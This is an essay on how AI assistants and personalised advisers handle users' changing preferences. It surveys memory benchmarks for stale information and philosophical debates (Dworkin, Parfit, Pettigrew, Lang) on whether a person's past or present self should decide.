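The histories are limited evidence of how a person changes. To protect privacy, the dataset behind them pools data from about ten people with similar interests and draws each artificial user from the pool. This preserves what such people tend to click on but deliberately breaks the link to any one person's behaviour over time. An apparent shift from cooking to running might combine one person's cooking with another's running. Thirty days is also a short time in which to distinguish a lasting change from a phase.

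The rule of waiting for a pattern fails when a single piece of evidence is decisive. Suppose a woman has for years asked an assistant to book tables for herself and her husband Tom, and then writes "Tom died on Sunday". That message makes hundreds of earlier requests out of date, but an assistant following the rule would keep booking tables for two.

Suppose her message is 1,000 times as probable if Tom has died as if he hasn't. (The figure isn't infinite, because she might be quoting a novel.) A clue that is only 1.1 times as probable under one explanation would have to occur more than 70 times, independently, to count for as much:

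$$\frac{\ln 1000}{\ln 1.1} \approx 72.5$$

Jiang and colleagues designed their rule for skipped videos, where it makes sense because a single skip is weak evidence. Systems shouldn't apply it to what people say about their lives.

Even a decisive event may leave a person's new preferences unclear. The assistant can tell from the message that Tom won't be at dinner, but not whether his widow wants to avoid the restaurant they both loved or go there on his birthday. It has good reason to stop relying on what it knew about her evenings out, but it doesn't yet know what she wants instead.

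### Three kinds of outdated memory

The easiest change to notice should be one that the user announces. *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* introduced ICF-Bench, a set of about 2,000 dialogues that includes cases where the user explicitly reverses an earlier instruction or preference. Models struggled when they had to disregard something earlier in the dialogue, though they did well otherwise. So even a plain "I've changed my mind" doesn't reliably remove the influence of what came before. *When Context Changes* (2026) found that when models wrongly gave an overwritten value, it tended to be one of the more recent ones. If a user moved from Seattle to Portland and then to Denver, a model would be more likely to answer Portland by mistake than Seattle. But the paper also cites a study with a different set-up in which models wrongly gave the earliest value.

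*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model notices changes that the user never states. For example, a user says that they cycle to work every day, and months later asks how to recover from a leg they broke playing basketball, without mentioning the commute again. The model is tested in three ways on each of 400 such scenarios. In this example, the first test is a direct question about whether the user still cycles to work. The second is a request that assumes the old fact, such as one for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides daily. The third is an ordinary request that mentions neither the bike nor the leg, such as one for a commuting plan for the week.

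In half the scenarios, the old and new information concern the same thing, as when someone who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, the new information undermines a different fact, as the broken leg undermines the commute. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest among existing models, with 55.2% overall, while GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. Chao and colleagues also built a prototype called CUPMEM on the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

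| System and scenario | Direct question | Request assuming the old fact | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, linked facts | 69% | 14% | 55% |
| CUPMEM, same fact | 91% | 78% | 32% |
| CUPMEM, linked facts | 89% | 75% | 43% |

When asked, Gemini nearly always said correctly that someone had moved house, but it usually went along with a request that assumed they hadn't. Some of this may be reasonable. If the cyclist asks for a maintenance plan, the request is new evidence that the leg may have healed. The expected inference also goes too far in some scenarios. In one, a user who was used to life in Portland mentions finding a bark scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The model is supposed to conclude that they no longer live in Portland, but they could be on holiday in Arizona.

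CUPMEM checks old memories when new information arrives instead of waiting for a question. It looks for memories the new information might affect, including ones on other subjects. It then keeps each memory, marks it stale, replaces it or marks the current state as unknown. The widow's evenings out, for example, should be marked unknown. CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but it did worse than Gemini on ordinary requests, so correct records didn't always lead to suitable plans.

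Other memory software often missed the conflict when new information arrived. LightMem, the best of the existing systems tested, retrieved the old memory among its top three results in 60.5% of cases, but flagged only 3.3% of those old memories for updating. The rest stayed in memory alongside the new information.

Marking a memory as stale is better than deleting it. The cyclist will probably ride again, and *PACMI* points out more generally that a memory can be useless for a current decision but still true of the past. "Used to cycle to work" would help if the user later asked how to get fit again.

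Real users also change things over and over. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, simulated ten people over periods of a week, a month and a quarter, with an average of 1,991 conversations each in the longest version. Between 32% and 37% of the operations on memory were updates or deletions. Their score penalises the use of obsolete information:

$$F = \max\bigl(0,\; P - \lambda(1-A)\bigr)$$

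$P$ is the share of the necessary current facts that an answer includes, $A$ is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out, and $\lambda$ is the share of all checked facts that are outdated. The penalty for including outdated facts is milder than it looks. If an answer needs four current facts and should leave out two outdated ones, then $\lambda = 1/3$, and an answer that includes all six still scores 67%.

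Even so, the penalty made a large difference. For systems with dedicated memory software, it grew from 18.2 points after a week to 29.5 after a quarter, on a combined scale of 300, because obsolete entries piled up. For models that read the conversations directly, it shrank from 32.6 to 17.8. The longer histories no longer fitted into their context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so these models accidentally lost old preferences along with useful facts.

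Uddin and colleagues examined 25 failed recommendations from the best memory system for that task. Sixteen failed because the system hadn't dropped an outdated preference. For example, it recommended a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary novels. The sample is small, and all the memory systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old model, but this is the error Maya would notice if her assistant kept recommending steakhouses.

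### Knowing and acting

An assistant that sends Maya to a steakhouse may not have noticed the change, or it may have noticed and not used what it knew. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, separated these by testing each of 1,000 preferences twice. For a user with a pollen allergy, one test asks "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The other asks for a spring picnic plan, and the system passes if its answer takes better account of the allergy than the same model's answer without any memory. The utilisation rate is the share of remembered preferences that the system also acted on:

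$$U = \frac{N_{\text{knew and acted}}}{N_{\text{knew and acted}} + N_{\text{knew but didn't act}}}$$

None of the 16 systems had an average rate much above two-thirds. GPT-4o could recall 99.0% of the preferences that users stated outright, but its average rate across all the ways of expressing a preference was 32.1%. Adding the memory software Mem0 to GPT-4o-mini raised its rate from 16.3% to 54.6%, perhaps because a short list of facts is easier to use than a long transcript. Rates were lowest for health preferences, where a failure could do the most harm.

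Feng and colleagues examined the 722 cases in which the system with Mem0 had identified a preference but not acted on it. To find out why, they first put the original conversation into the prompt. That fixed 30.7% of the cases, so in those the software had failed to retrieve the conversation. In another 53.0%, the model acted correctly only when they stated the preference explicitly, so it had failed to infer the preference from the conversation. In the remaining 16.2%, the model didn't act on the preference even then.

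These preferences never changed, and each appeared in a single passage with little to contradict it. A changed preference is harder to handle because the old version is still in the record and may have far more evidence behind it. GPT-6 Astra was still wrong about half the time when given HorizonBench's sentence stating the change. In Chao and colleagues' tests, one model, Qwen3.5-27B, recognised 76% of the simpler changes when asked but adapted to only 39% in ordinary requests.

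Checking an assistant's memory is therefore a poor way for a user to predict its behaviour. Maya could ask whether she still eats meat, be told correctly that she has stopped, and still find a steakhouse at the top of Friday's list.

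## When a person changes, should the past or the present self decide?

Suppose Maya's assistant makes none of these mistakes. It knows that she has changed for good and acts accordingly. That settles the choice of restaurant, since nobody thinks she owes it to her former self to keep eating steak. But suppose that two years ago Maya cared about comedy more than almost anything else. The hospital kept offering her a regular Saturday shift, which would pay better and might lead to promotion, but Saturday is the main night for stand-up. She told her assistant to turn the shift down whenever it came up, even if she later asked it to accept. Since then she has lost interest in comedy. She is well, has thought it over, and wants the shift.

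Benjamin Lang uses the term "Anchoring Problem" for the difficulty of choosing between a user's earlier and present values. Philosophers debated similar choices long before AI advisers existed, mostly about medical treatment, promises and decisions such as whether to have a child.

### The case for the present self

One argument for letting the present person's preferences decide has three premises. First, only the present Maya can make the choice. Her past self can't learn that the comedy club has closed or that the family needs the money. Second, the present Maya bears the first effects, because she will be working on Saturday. Third, people may revoke consent. If a patient signs a consent form for an operation and changes her mind on the way to the operating theatre, the surgeon has to stop, however sincere she was when she signed.

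The present self bears the first effects of a decision, but this supports its claim to decide less than it seems to, because later selves bear the later effects. Someone who starts smoking at 20 gets the pleasure then and the cough at 60. If bearing the effects gives a self authority, future selves should have a say too. The right to revoke consent is also limited, since it lets the patient refuse the operation but doesn't entitle her to a different one. Maya only needs to cancel her own instruction, so that right is enough for her.

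The philosopher Brian Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, gives a more general reason to doubt that the past self has any special claim. A time-slice is a person at a single time. Hedden describes a physicist, Fickle Frank, who changes his mind about quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything new, and a conference where physicists hold just as many different views. Frank seems irrational, but the conference doesn't. Hedden thinks this is because the physicists at the conference have different evidence, while Frank has the same evidence all day. If he's right, the example doesn't show that people must agree with their earlier selves any more than they must agree with others.

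He defends two principles. The first is that the attitudes someone ought to have at a given time don't depend directly on their attitudes at other times. The second is that their beliefs about their own past or future attitudes should play the same role in their thinking as their beliefs about other people's attitudes. To support these principles, he imagines a machine that scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and builds one exact copy of her in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. But we can know what each copy ought to believe without settling that, because it depends on the evidence she has now.

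That paper covers only belief. In his book *Reasons without Persons*, Hedden extends the view to preferences and actions. If he is right, Maya isn't irrational to drop comedy, however long she loved it. But her old wishes may still count. On his view, her past self has the same standing as other people, and other people's wishes often matter to what we should do.

Planning is the hardest thing for this view to explain. Suppose Maya decides in January to spend her summer holiday in Portugal, and in March she looks for a hotel. It would be odd for her to compare Portugal with Greece from scratch. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that rationality must include at least one norm that connects different times, namely that we should fill in the details of our partial plans. Podgorski (2016) goes further and holds that the norms of rationality govern processes that take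 time, such as reasoning. Hedden answers that coherence over time is a by-product, because Maya will generally reach the same conclusion in March if her evidence hasn't changed.

That works better for beliefs than for plans. If Portugal and Greece were equally good in January, they are probably still equally good in March, and Maya's evidence gives her no reason to stick with Portugal. So the critics may well be right that plans need a norm of their own. But that norm wouldn't help the past Maya's case, because a requirement to fill in the plans you have doesn't require you to keep a plan you have deliberately given up.

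### The case for the past self

The best-known defence of past decisions is *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986). He asked why we should ever respect a choice that we think is bad for the person who makes it. One answer, which he called the evidentiary view, is that people usually know their own interests best. Dworkin rejected this because we also respect choices that people themselves believe are against their interests. For example, many smokers wish they didn't smoke, and someone might refuse treatment she knows she needs so that another patient can have it.

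Dworkin preferred the integrity view, on which autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own values. People who care about their lives as a whole will care about what happens to them if they develop dementia. So he concluded that a competent person's decisions about later treatment keep their authority after the person loses competence, even if the person then wants something different. He called this precedent autonomy.

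It applies only if the person didn't change their mind while still competent, a condition that matters a great deal for someone like Maya. Dworkin's example is a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one out of weakness. This is a Ulysses contract, which people use to bind themselves in advance against their own later wishes. In Homer's story, Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas. People with bipolar disorder sometimes make a similar arrangement with their doctors, asking for treatment during a future manic episode even if they refuse it then.

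Suppose a Jehovah's Witness has asked his doctors not to give him blood, but then needs it after an accident and pleads for it. If he is still competent, Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. But if the accident has left him temporarily deranged, Dworkin thinks a transfusion would violate his autonomy. He would regret the transfusion in both cases, so the difference is whether he has the capacity to overrule his earlier decision.

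In *Later selves and moral principles*, Derek Parfit (1973) reached a similar view about promises. Suppose a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. Parfit thought the smoker can't release the friend by begging, because addiction clouds his judgement. He said the same of extreme pain and of the extraordinary temptation that Ulysses faced. But most of us believe that when we are of sound mind, we can always release someone from a promise they made to us, whatever its terms. Unlike Parfit, Dworkin counted at least some cases of giving in to great temptation as exercises of autonomy.

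The difference in stakes may explain part of this disagreement. A friend who refuses to hand over a cigarette leaves the smoker free to buy one, whereas a doctor who withholds blood leaves the Witness to die. It seems reasonable to demand much more before following a past decision when doing so would lead to someone's death.

Dworkin and Parfit both give the past Maya little support. She was competent and thinking clearly when she changed her mind, so on Dworkin's account she has simply made a new decision. Her instruction said "even if I ask", but Parfit's point about promises applies to that clause too. She can't make an instruction irrevocable by adding that she may not revoke it.

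### Margo

The two sides disagree about people who can no longer make such decisions. Bae (2018), in *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*, recounts that Dworkin discussed the case of Margo in his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*. Andrew Firlik, a medical student, had met Margo when she had advanced dementia and described her as "one of the happiest people I have known". Dworkin imagined that before she became ill, she had signed an advance directive, a document about her future medical care. As Cowley (2018) summarises the case in *Dementia, identity and the role of friends*, she had refused life-saving treatment. She now recognises nobody and remembers nothing of her life, and she develops pneumonia, which is easy to treat but will kill her if untreated. Dworkin held that her doctors should follow the directive and let her die.

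Precedent autonomy implies that conclusion because Margo was competent when she decided, her decision covered the situation she is now in, and she never withdrew it while she could.

The case for the present self only partly fits Margo. She can't make a choice about antibiotics, and she hasn't revoked the directive, since she no longer understands that it exists. Of the three premises, only the one about effects clearly holds. Without treatment, she will lose days that she would have enjoyed. Kindness therefore gives us a strong reason to treat her, but it doesn't show that her present self has the authority to decide.

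The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, argued that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she argued for limiting such directives because deciding in advance has shortcomings and because we have duties to protect people living with disabilities. The first reason is hard to deny, since a healthy person who signs a directive has never had dementia and may picture years of fear and confusion when she would in fact have been cheerful.

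Dworkin conceded that people are poor judges of their interests in circumstances they have never met, but he thought this undermined past decisions only on the evidentiary view. If autonomy is the right to shape one's own life, it includes the right to do so badly. He admitted that his position had "austere consequences", because it would mean refusing life-saving care to someone who pleads for it. He wrote that we might be unable to refuse, and might have good reasons not to, but that we should then admit we are overriding the patient's autonomy.

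In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska disputes a premise of Dworkin's argument, that people with dementia have lost the capacity for autonomy. She argues that many of them can still value things, not merely want them. If so, their present attitudes may carry some of the authority that Dworkin reserved for their past ones. Her argument is most convincing for people in the earlier stages. Dworkin accepted that someone with mild dementia, whose choices are fairly stable and fit their earlier life, is still in charge of their life. It's harder to say what Margo values if she remembers nothing from one day to the next.

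Much should depend on what the directive says. If Margo's refuses treatment "if I develop dementia", she may never have considered that she could be happy in that state, so Dresser's objection is a good reason not to let her die. If she wrote "even if I seem content", her doctors could no longer say that she hadn't foreseen her situation, though they might still treat her out of compassion.

### One person or a series of selves?

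Precedent autonomy also depends on the woman with pneumonia being the same person who signed the directive. If she is not, the directive would amount to one person's decision that another should die. Dworkin believed that a person survives even the most serious dementia, but granted that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if he was wrong.

Parfit offered a way to think about this without a yes or no, by distinguishing two relations between the parts of a life. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or still having the same character trait. Continuity is an unbroken chain of such links. A woman of 70 who remembers nothing of a day when she was 20 still has continuity of memory with that day if on each day since then she has remembered the day before.

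Connectedness comes in degrees. If a tenth of the remaining links broke every year, the share left after 20 years would be

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

The chain would never have broken, but only about an eighth of the original links would remain. Parfit compared people with nations. Once we know how much of England's population and political system survived the Norman Conquest, there is no further fact about whether England was still the same nation. If personal identity is like that, he thought, we may sometimes describe a life more accurately as successive selves.

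This makes it more plausible that old promises lose their force, since a later self may be only weakly connected to the one who made them. Parfit said that his view supports this claim but doesn't prove it. His view could also strengthen the position of a past self, as he showed with the example of a young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates. The nobleman is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

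Years later he does ask. His judgement is unimpaired, so ordinarily he could release her from her promise. But she may feel that she made it to the young man she married, and that this middle-aged cynic is someone else, who cannot release her.

By this reasoning, anyone could dismiss the considered opinion of a spouse who had changed enough, by saying that they take instructions only from someone who no longer exists. Parfit could answer that the wife has obligations to both men, and that he never said the promise outweighs everything else. But his theory still doesn't fully support the young man's request. If connectedness comes in degrees, losing one set of ideals doesn't end a self. The husband presumably still has most of his memories and much of his character, so he should have most of the authority to release her from the promise.

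The same goes for Maya, who has lost one interest but kept her family, her job and her memories. Margo has lost far more. If connectedness matters as Parfit thought, those losses weaken her directive, because the woman who signed it had less of a stake in the life it would end.

### Choices that change the chooser

Sometimes a choice changes the person who makes it. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul discussed experiences that teach people something they couldn't learn any other way and also change what they care about. Her main example is having a child. The usual way to decide is to imagine each outcome and ask how much one would value it. Paul argued that people who have never been parents can't do this, because they don't know what being a parent will be like for them or what they will value once they are one.

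This is a problem for both simple answers. The person choosing knows too little about the life she is choosing, and the parent she may become knows it well but has values that the choice created. Pettigrew discusses a related worry, raised by Paul and Cass Sunstein, in a paper on nudges (ways of presenting options that steer people without forbidding anything). The worry is that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values, which makes their approval poor evidence that the nudge was legitimate. This is more serious when the adviser caused the change.

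Paul suggested that people can still choose rationally if they ask whether they want to discover who they would become. A natural objection is that people can choose without knowing what parenthood is like. They only need probabilities for how much they would value it, which they could estimate from what happened to people like them. Paul replied that someone who decides this way defers to statistics about strangers on a deeply personal choice. This reply has some force, but people who ignored everyone else's experience would choose worse, and not obviously more authentically.

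Many changes aren't like this at all. Maya has worked Saturdays and has performed on Saturdays, so she knows what both are like.

### Giving each self a weight

If no single self should always decide, perhaps they should share the decision. Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group whose members are that person's past, present and future selves. The chooser uses her present beliefs about what is likely to happen, but combines the values of all her selves. When the outcome of option $a$ is certain, its score is

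$$V(a) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, U_i(a)$$

Here $U_i(a)$ is how much self $i$ values that outcome, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that self. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose option A is to keep Saturdays free for comedy and option B is to take the shift. Maya's selves value them as follows.

| Option | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: comedy | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| B: shift | 0 | 8 | 6 |

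With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the shift wins:

$$V(A) = 0.2(10) + 0.5(2) + 0.3(4) = 4.2$$
$$V(B) = 0.2(0) + 0.5(8) + 0.3(6) = 5.8$$

With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, comedy wins by 7.2 to 2.8. Nothing about Maya's values has changed between the two sums. In general, comedy wins when

$$10\,\alpha_{\text{past}} > 6\,\alpha_{\text{present}} + 2\,\alpha_{\text{future}}$$

Equal weights, which may seem fair, give comedy 5.3 and the shift 4.7. Maya would have to spend her Saturdays on something she no longer wants and never will again, because a former self wanted it so much. Pettigrew says rationality can't require equal weights, since they can alienate people from their own decisions in this way.

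The scores also have to be on the same scale. If the past Maya's 10 should have been a 20, the first set of weights would favour comedy by 6.2 to 5.8. Pettigrew spends a chapter on how to compare values between selves. The difficulty is also practical, since people may describe an old passion more or less strongly than they felt it at the time.

One of Pettigrew's own examples shows what the method can recommend when a choice changes someone's values. Aneri is choosing between joining the police and working as a conservation officer. She now values the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will value the job at 10. If she goes into conservation, her values will stay as they are. Suppose she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of $\alpha$. She should join the police if

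$$3\alpha + 10(1-\alpha) > 5, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \alpha < \tfrac{5}{7}$$

So unless Aneri's present self gets more than about 71% of the weight, she should take the job she now likes less and let it change her. Some people will find that sensible, since people often come to like a career after they start it. Others will think it rewards Aneri for becoming easier to please.

The method doesn't always favour the choice people will later be glad they made. Pettigrew imagines two menus. One offers lemon sorbet with a pill that makes you love sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more. The other offers chocolate ice cream with a pill that makes you hate both, but chocolate slightly less. You would wish for chocolate with the first menu and be glad you weren't eating sorbet with the second, but the first is still clearly better because you would love what you were eating.

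### What could justify the weights?

Because the weights can reverse the answer, the theory depends on having good reasons for choosing them. Pettigrew finds few strict rules for this, but offers considerations that people might reflect on. Most come from Parfit's idea that we should care more about the selves we are more closely connected to.

Two selves may be connected by shared memories and beliefs, which usually gives more weight to selves that are closer in time. They may also be connected by shared values. Pettigrew applies this second kind of connection to Fernando, who can make a binding commitment now to give 10% of his pension to charity, but expects that in retirement he will want to leave that money to his children. The retired Fernando's values are far from his present ones, so his retired self gets less weight, and Fernando should make the commitment. If the retired Fernando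 felt even more strongly about his children, his values would be even further from his present ones, and he would get even less weight.

This gives the present self a suspicious advantage, because the selves who disagree with it most lose influence even though the decision could hurt them most. There is little point in consulting other selves if they lose influence by disagreeing. Pettigrew can reply that people also do more for friends who share their values than for strangers who don't. That may explain the weights, but Pettigrew would then come close to admitting that the present self decides and consults the others when it wants to.

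Pettigrew's strongest argument for the past self relies on sacrifice. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies with the example of Roshni, whose grandmother gave up her own pastimes to educate her and hoped she would go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to give that hope some weight, even after her grandmother has died. Pettigrew argues that the same holds within one life. Blandine spent years wanting to be a musician and gave up time with her friends to practise and study. Now she wants to be a physicist, and she has a place at university partly because of that work. Pettigrew concludes that she must give at least some weight to what her past selves wanted.

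But his definition of sacrifice makes this hard to defend. He counts an action as a sacrifice only if the person neither expects nor intends to get something back, which rules out favours done to put others in debt. If the young Blandine practised so that she would become a musician, she was making an investment, and on his definition the older Blandine owes her nothing. If she worked so that her older self would be free to choose, she made a real sacrifice, but the older Blandine can honour it by choosing physics. Pettigrew seems right that past wishes can count for something, but it is less clear that they can count for much against what a competent person now wants.

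Weights that depend on connectedness also change as people do, and this can lose them money. Maya might pay £20 in January to get out of the Saturday shift and £20 in June to get it back, ending up where she started but £40 poorer. The philosopher Arif Ahmed has argued that being vulnerable to such losses makes these weights irrational. Pettigrew accepts that people who weigh their selves this way will often be open to exploitation, but he denies that this makes them irrational. His view seems fair when the change is real. We don't usually call someone irrational for paying for a wedding and later for a divorce, even though they have spent money to return to being single.

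This advice is for people choosing for themselves. Someone choosing for another person isn't free to set the weights in the same way, because whoever sets them can determine the result. An adviser who gave Maya's past self a weight of 0.6 without asking her would be overruling her, even if the arithmetic looked neutral.

### Commitments and habits

Maya's past self at least made a decision. Most of what other people know about someone's past is what that person usually did, and Dworkin insisted that this has a different status. He mentions a court case in which a family persuaded a judge to end a patient's treatment by arguing that he had been a vigorous man who loved physical activity, and so wouldn't have wanted to live without it. Dworkin thought such reasoning could help show what was in the patient's interests, but that it had nothing to do with precedent autonomy, which requires an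 actual past decision about the person's present circumstances. Autonomy lets people construct their own lives, rather than having others construct the life they think would suit someone's character.

Suppose Maya had never given her assistant any instruction, but had turned down every Saturday shift for two years. The assistant would have good reason to predict that she would turn down the next one. If she then said she wanted it, the prediction would be wrong, and her past self would have no claim to weigh against the request, because turning down shifts was only a habit and she had never promised or decided anything about future ones.

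Her instruction was a commitment she made only to herself, so she can cancel it. If she had promised another comedian to perform a two-person show on the first Saturday in June, losing interest in comedy wouldn't release her from that promise. Only the other comedian could release her, and if he refused, she should probably do the show and start the shift a week later. Her past decision would bind her, even though she is competent and has changed her mind, because someone else would be relying on it.

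The line between habits and commitments isn't always sharp. A man who has kept kosher for thirty years may never have announced a decision to do so, but it would be strange to call it a habit, like always taking the same train. His record is excellent evidence of a conviction, and if he is unconscious in hospital, the staff should order him kosher meals for when he wakes. But it is still only evidence, which other people have to interpret. If he wakes with a clear head and asks for bacon, his record might justify asking whether he is sure, but it doesn't give the staff the right to refuse.

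## How can an adviser tell a change of values from a lapse?

Maya had a strong claim to the Saturday shift because she was well, had thought it over and no longer cared about comedy. We know this only because it is part of the example. A real adviser might hear just that she wants the shift, perhaps two days after a bad night on stage. It would have to work out whether her values had changed or she was only discouraged.

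Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, discusses this problem for personalised AI advisers, which would help people live by their own values rather than by a fixed creed such as utilitarianism or Calvinism. The Anchoring Problem is whether such an adviser should "drop anchor", holding to the values the user started with, or "chase the horizon", adjusting to whatever values the user has now. An adviser that always dropped anchor would still be coaching Maya for the stage years after she lost interest. One that always chased the horizon might agree on Friday night that she should give up comedy and on Sunday morning that she shouldn't.

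The adviser he imagines keeps two models of the user. One, a digital duplicate, represents the user's present beliefs, values and habits. The other represents the aspirational self, the person the user wishes to become. The adviser builds both models from interviews, questionnaires and perhaps records such as purchases, and can revise them. It then gives the advice most likely to narrow the gap between the two.

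The aspirational self is harder to model. Most people have only a rough idea of who they want to be, and parts of that idea may be unrealistic or contradict each other. The model also has to include how they want to get there. Lang gives the example of someone who wants to lose 20 pounds, but not in a single month by any means necessary. Del Rosario's unspoken exception for holidays was a similar condition.

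### The lapsed vegetarian

Suppose a woman is staying with a generous host who serves meat, and she asks her adviser whether to eat it. The adviser models her as a lapsed vegetarian who wants to give up meat again, so it reminds her of that goal. She replies that this isn't who she is.

Lang gives three possible explanations. The models may be faulty. For example, she may once have avoided meat only because she lived with a vegetarian, and the adviser mistook that for a conviction. The models may also have been accurate, but her values have since changed. Or she may still think she shouldn't eat meat, but the food smells good and it is easier to deny the ideal than to admit she is falling short of it. The last explanation involves either akrasia (acting against one's better judgement) or ignorance of what she really values.

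Her choice of words may help. Saying she "never" held the ideal suggests that the model was wrong about her, while saying she "no longer" holds it suggests that her values have changed. But someone making excuses for a lapse could say either, and might sincerely believe it.

Ordinary weakness of will is much easier to deal with. If she says "I know I shouldn't, but I'm going to", the adviser still knows what she values and can help her plan for the next dinner. The difficulty comes when she disowns the value. Lang discusses a similar case, in which a utilitarian is advised to give away far more money than he wants to and decides that utilitarianism is too demanding. He could say the same thing whether he is turning "I find this too hard" into "this isn't required", which would be an excuse, or has learned from the advice that he never accepted such a demanding morality.

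### Wanting to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* offers a way to describe what goes wrong in a lapse. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a drug. A higher-order desire is about one's own desires. Frankfurt imagined two addicts who both crave a drug. One wishes the craving didn't move him to act, while the other is happy that it does. They may take the drug equally often, but only the first is acting on a desire he doesn't want to act on.

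The adviser could ask the vegetarian whether she wants to want the meat. That would help if she were torn and knew it. It helps less in Lang's hard case, because there she disowns the higher-order desire itself, her wish to be a vegetarian. Whether she has lost that wish or is pretending to have lost it, she will give the same answer.

Frankfurt's account also leaves it unclear why higher-order desires should have more authority. People can pick up such desires from a strict parent or a diet magazine. Newman, Bloom and Knobe's study describes a man who was attracted to other men but believed it was wrong to act on the attraction. He presumably wanted not to feel it, but many people would hope that he lost that wish rather than the attraction.

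Lang explains why people lapse using the philosopher Agnes Callard's 2018 account of aspiration. Callard distinguishes extrinsic conflicts, in which someone can't have two things she values, from intrinsic ones, in which the values themselves oppose each other. Someone with one day in a town might have to choose between a hike and a concert, but this conflict is extrinsic because loving mountains doesn't count against loving Beethoven. The vegetarian's conflict is intrinsic. From the point of view she endorses, the taste of meat is no reason to eat it, but from the other point of view it is an excellent reason. Lang compares this to the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit but never both at once. The vegetarian can't weigh the two views against each other because each one excludes the other's reasons.

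On this account, the akratic person has a dominant view, which she has thought about and endorses, and a subordinate one, which she sometimes acts on. Deciding to become a vegetarian doesn't stop someone liking meat. Lapses are therefore normal while a person is still acquiring a value, and eating one steak is poor evidence that she has given it up.

Akrasia seems possible even when a conflict is only extrinsic, although Lang concludes that an adviser can rule it out in such cases. Rest and writing are compatible values, but watching a fourth episode when you think you should be finishing your novel looks like a standard case of akrasia. Lang's rule would also mean that Maya couldn't be akratic about the shift, because comedy and extra money don't oppose each other, but she might take the shift out of stage fright, against her better judgement.

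Callard's account is more useful for people who are trying to acquire a value. Someone may start listening to classical music because she hopes to love it one day, though she can't yet hear what is good about it or fully explain it. Callard calls her reasons proleptic, meaning that she acts on them before she can fully grasp them. So a subordinate view can be the remains of an old value or the beginning of a new one. If the vegetarian enjoys the host's meal, she may be slipping, or she may be starting to care more about hospitality than about dietary rules.

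### Huckleberry Finn

Lang thinks an adviser should support the user's considered view by default, but that this view should remain open to challenge. He illustrates why with Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, in which Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes that helping him is wrong, because he has grown up thinking of Jim as somebody's property. He decides to turn Jim in. But when men hunting for runaway slaves question Huck, he lies to protect Jim, and afterwards he feels guilty and weak. Philosophers call this inverse akrasia, because Huck acts against his judgement and does the right thing.

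Suppose Huck had one of Lang's advisers. His duplicate would keep helping Jim, and his aspirational self would have the courage to report him. The advice most likely to narrow that gap would help Huck send Jim back into slavery. Huck's guilt would make the mistake worse, because Lang suggests treating a feeling of having betrayed one's integrity as evidence of akrasia. Lang accepts that such evidence can mislead, and mentions Huck as the reason.

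The adviser in this example correctly reads Huck as akratic. To see that his lapse is better than his judgement, it would need a view about slavery, but Lang's adviser doesn't give its own moral opinions. It only works out what users would tell themselves if they were more like the people they wish to be. As one safeguard, Lang suggests excluding values that fall outside the range of present-day moral debate. In Huck's society, however, that filter would have allowed slavery and might have excluded helping Jim.

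We side with Huck because we are sure slavery is wrong. Most lapses aren't like his, and an adviser can't assume that a user who breaks her diet is being similarly wise.

### When engagement goes up and welfare goes down

An adviser that ignores what users say about their ideals and looks only at what they choose may misjudge what they want. Many online platforms rely on choices in this way, and *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this can fail even when a platform cares only about its users' happiness. The paper compares such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away. If it had been salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

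Their model divides a user into an impulsive self, who reacts to the item on the screen, and a forward-looking self, who considers the whole session. If a video appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise the forward-looking self decides whether to stay. The model has four quantities:

- $\bar v$ is the average value of a video to the forward-looking self.
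- $W$ is the value of whatever else she could do in that time.
- $q$ is the probability, after each video, that the forward-looking self still wants more.
- $p$ is the probability that the impulsive self keeps her watching, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

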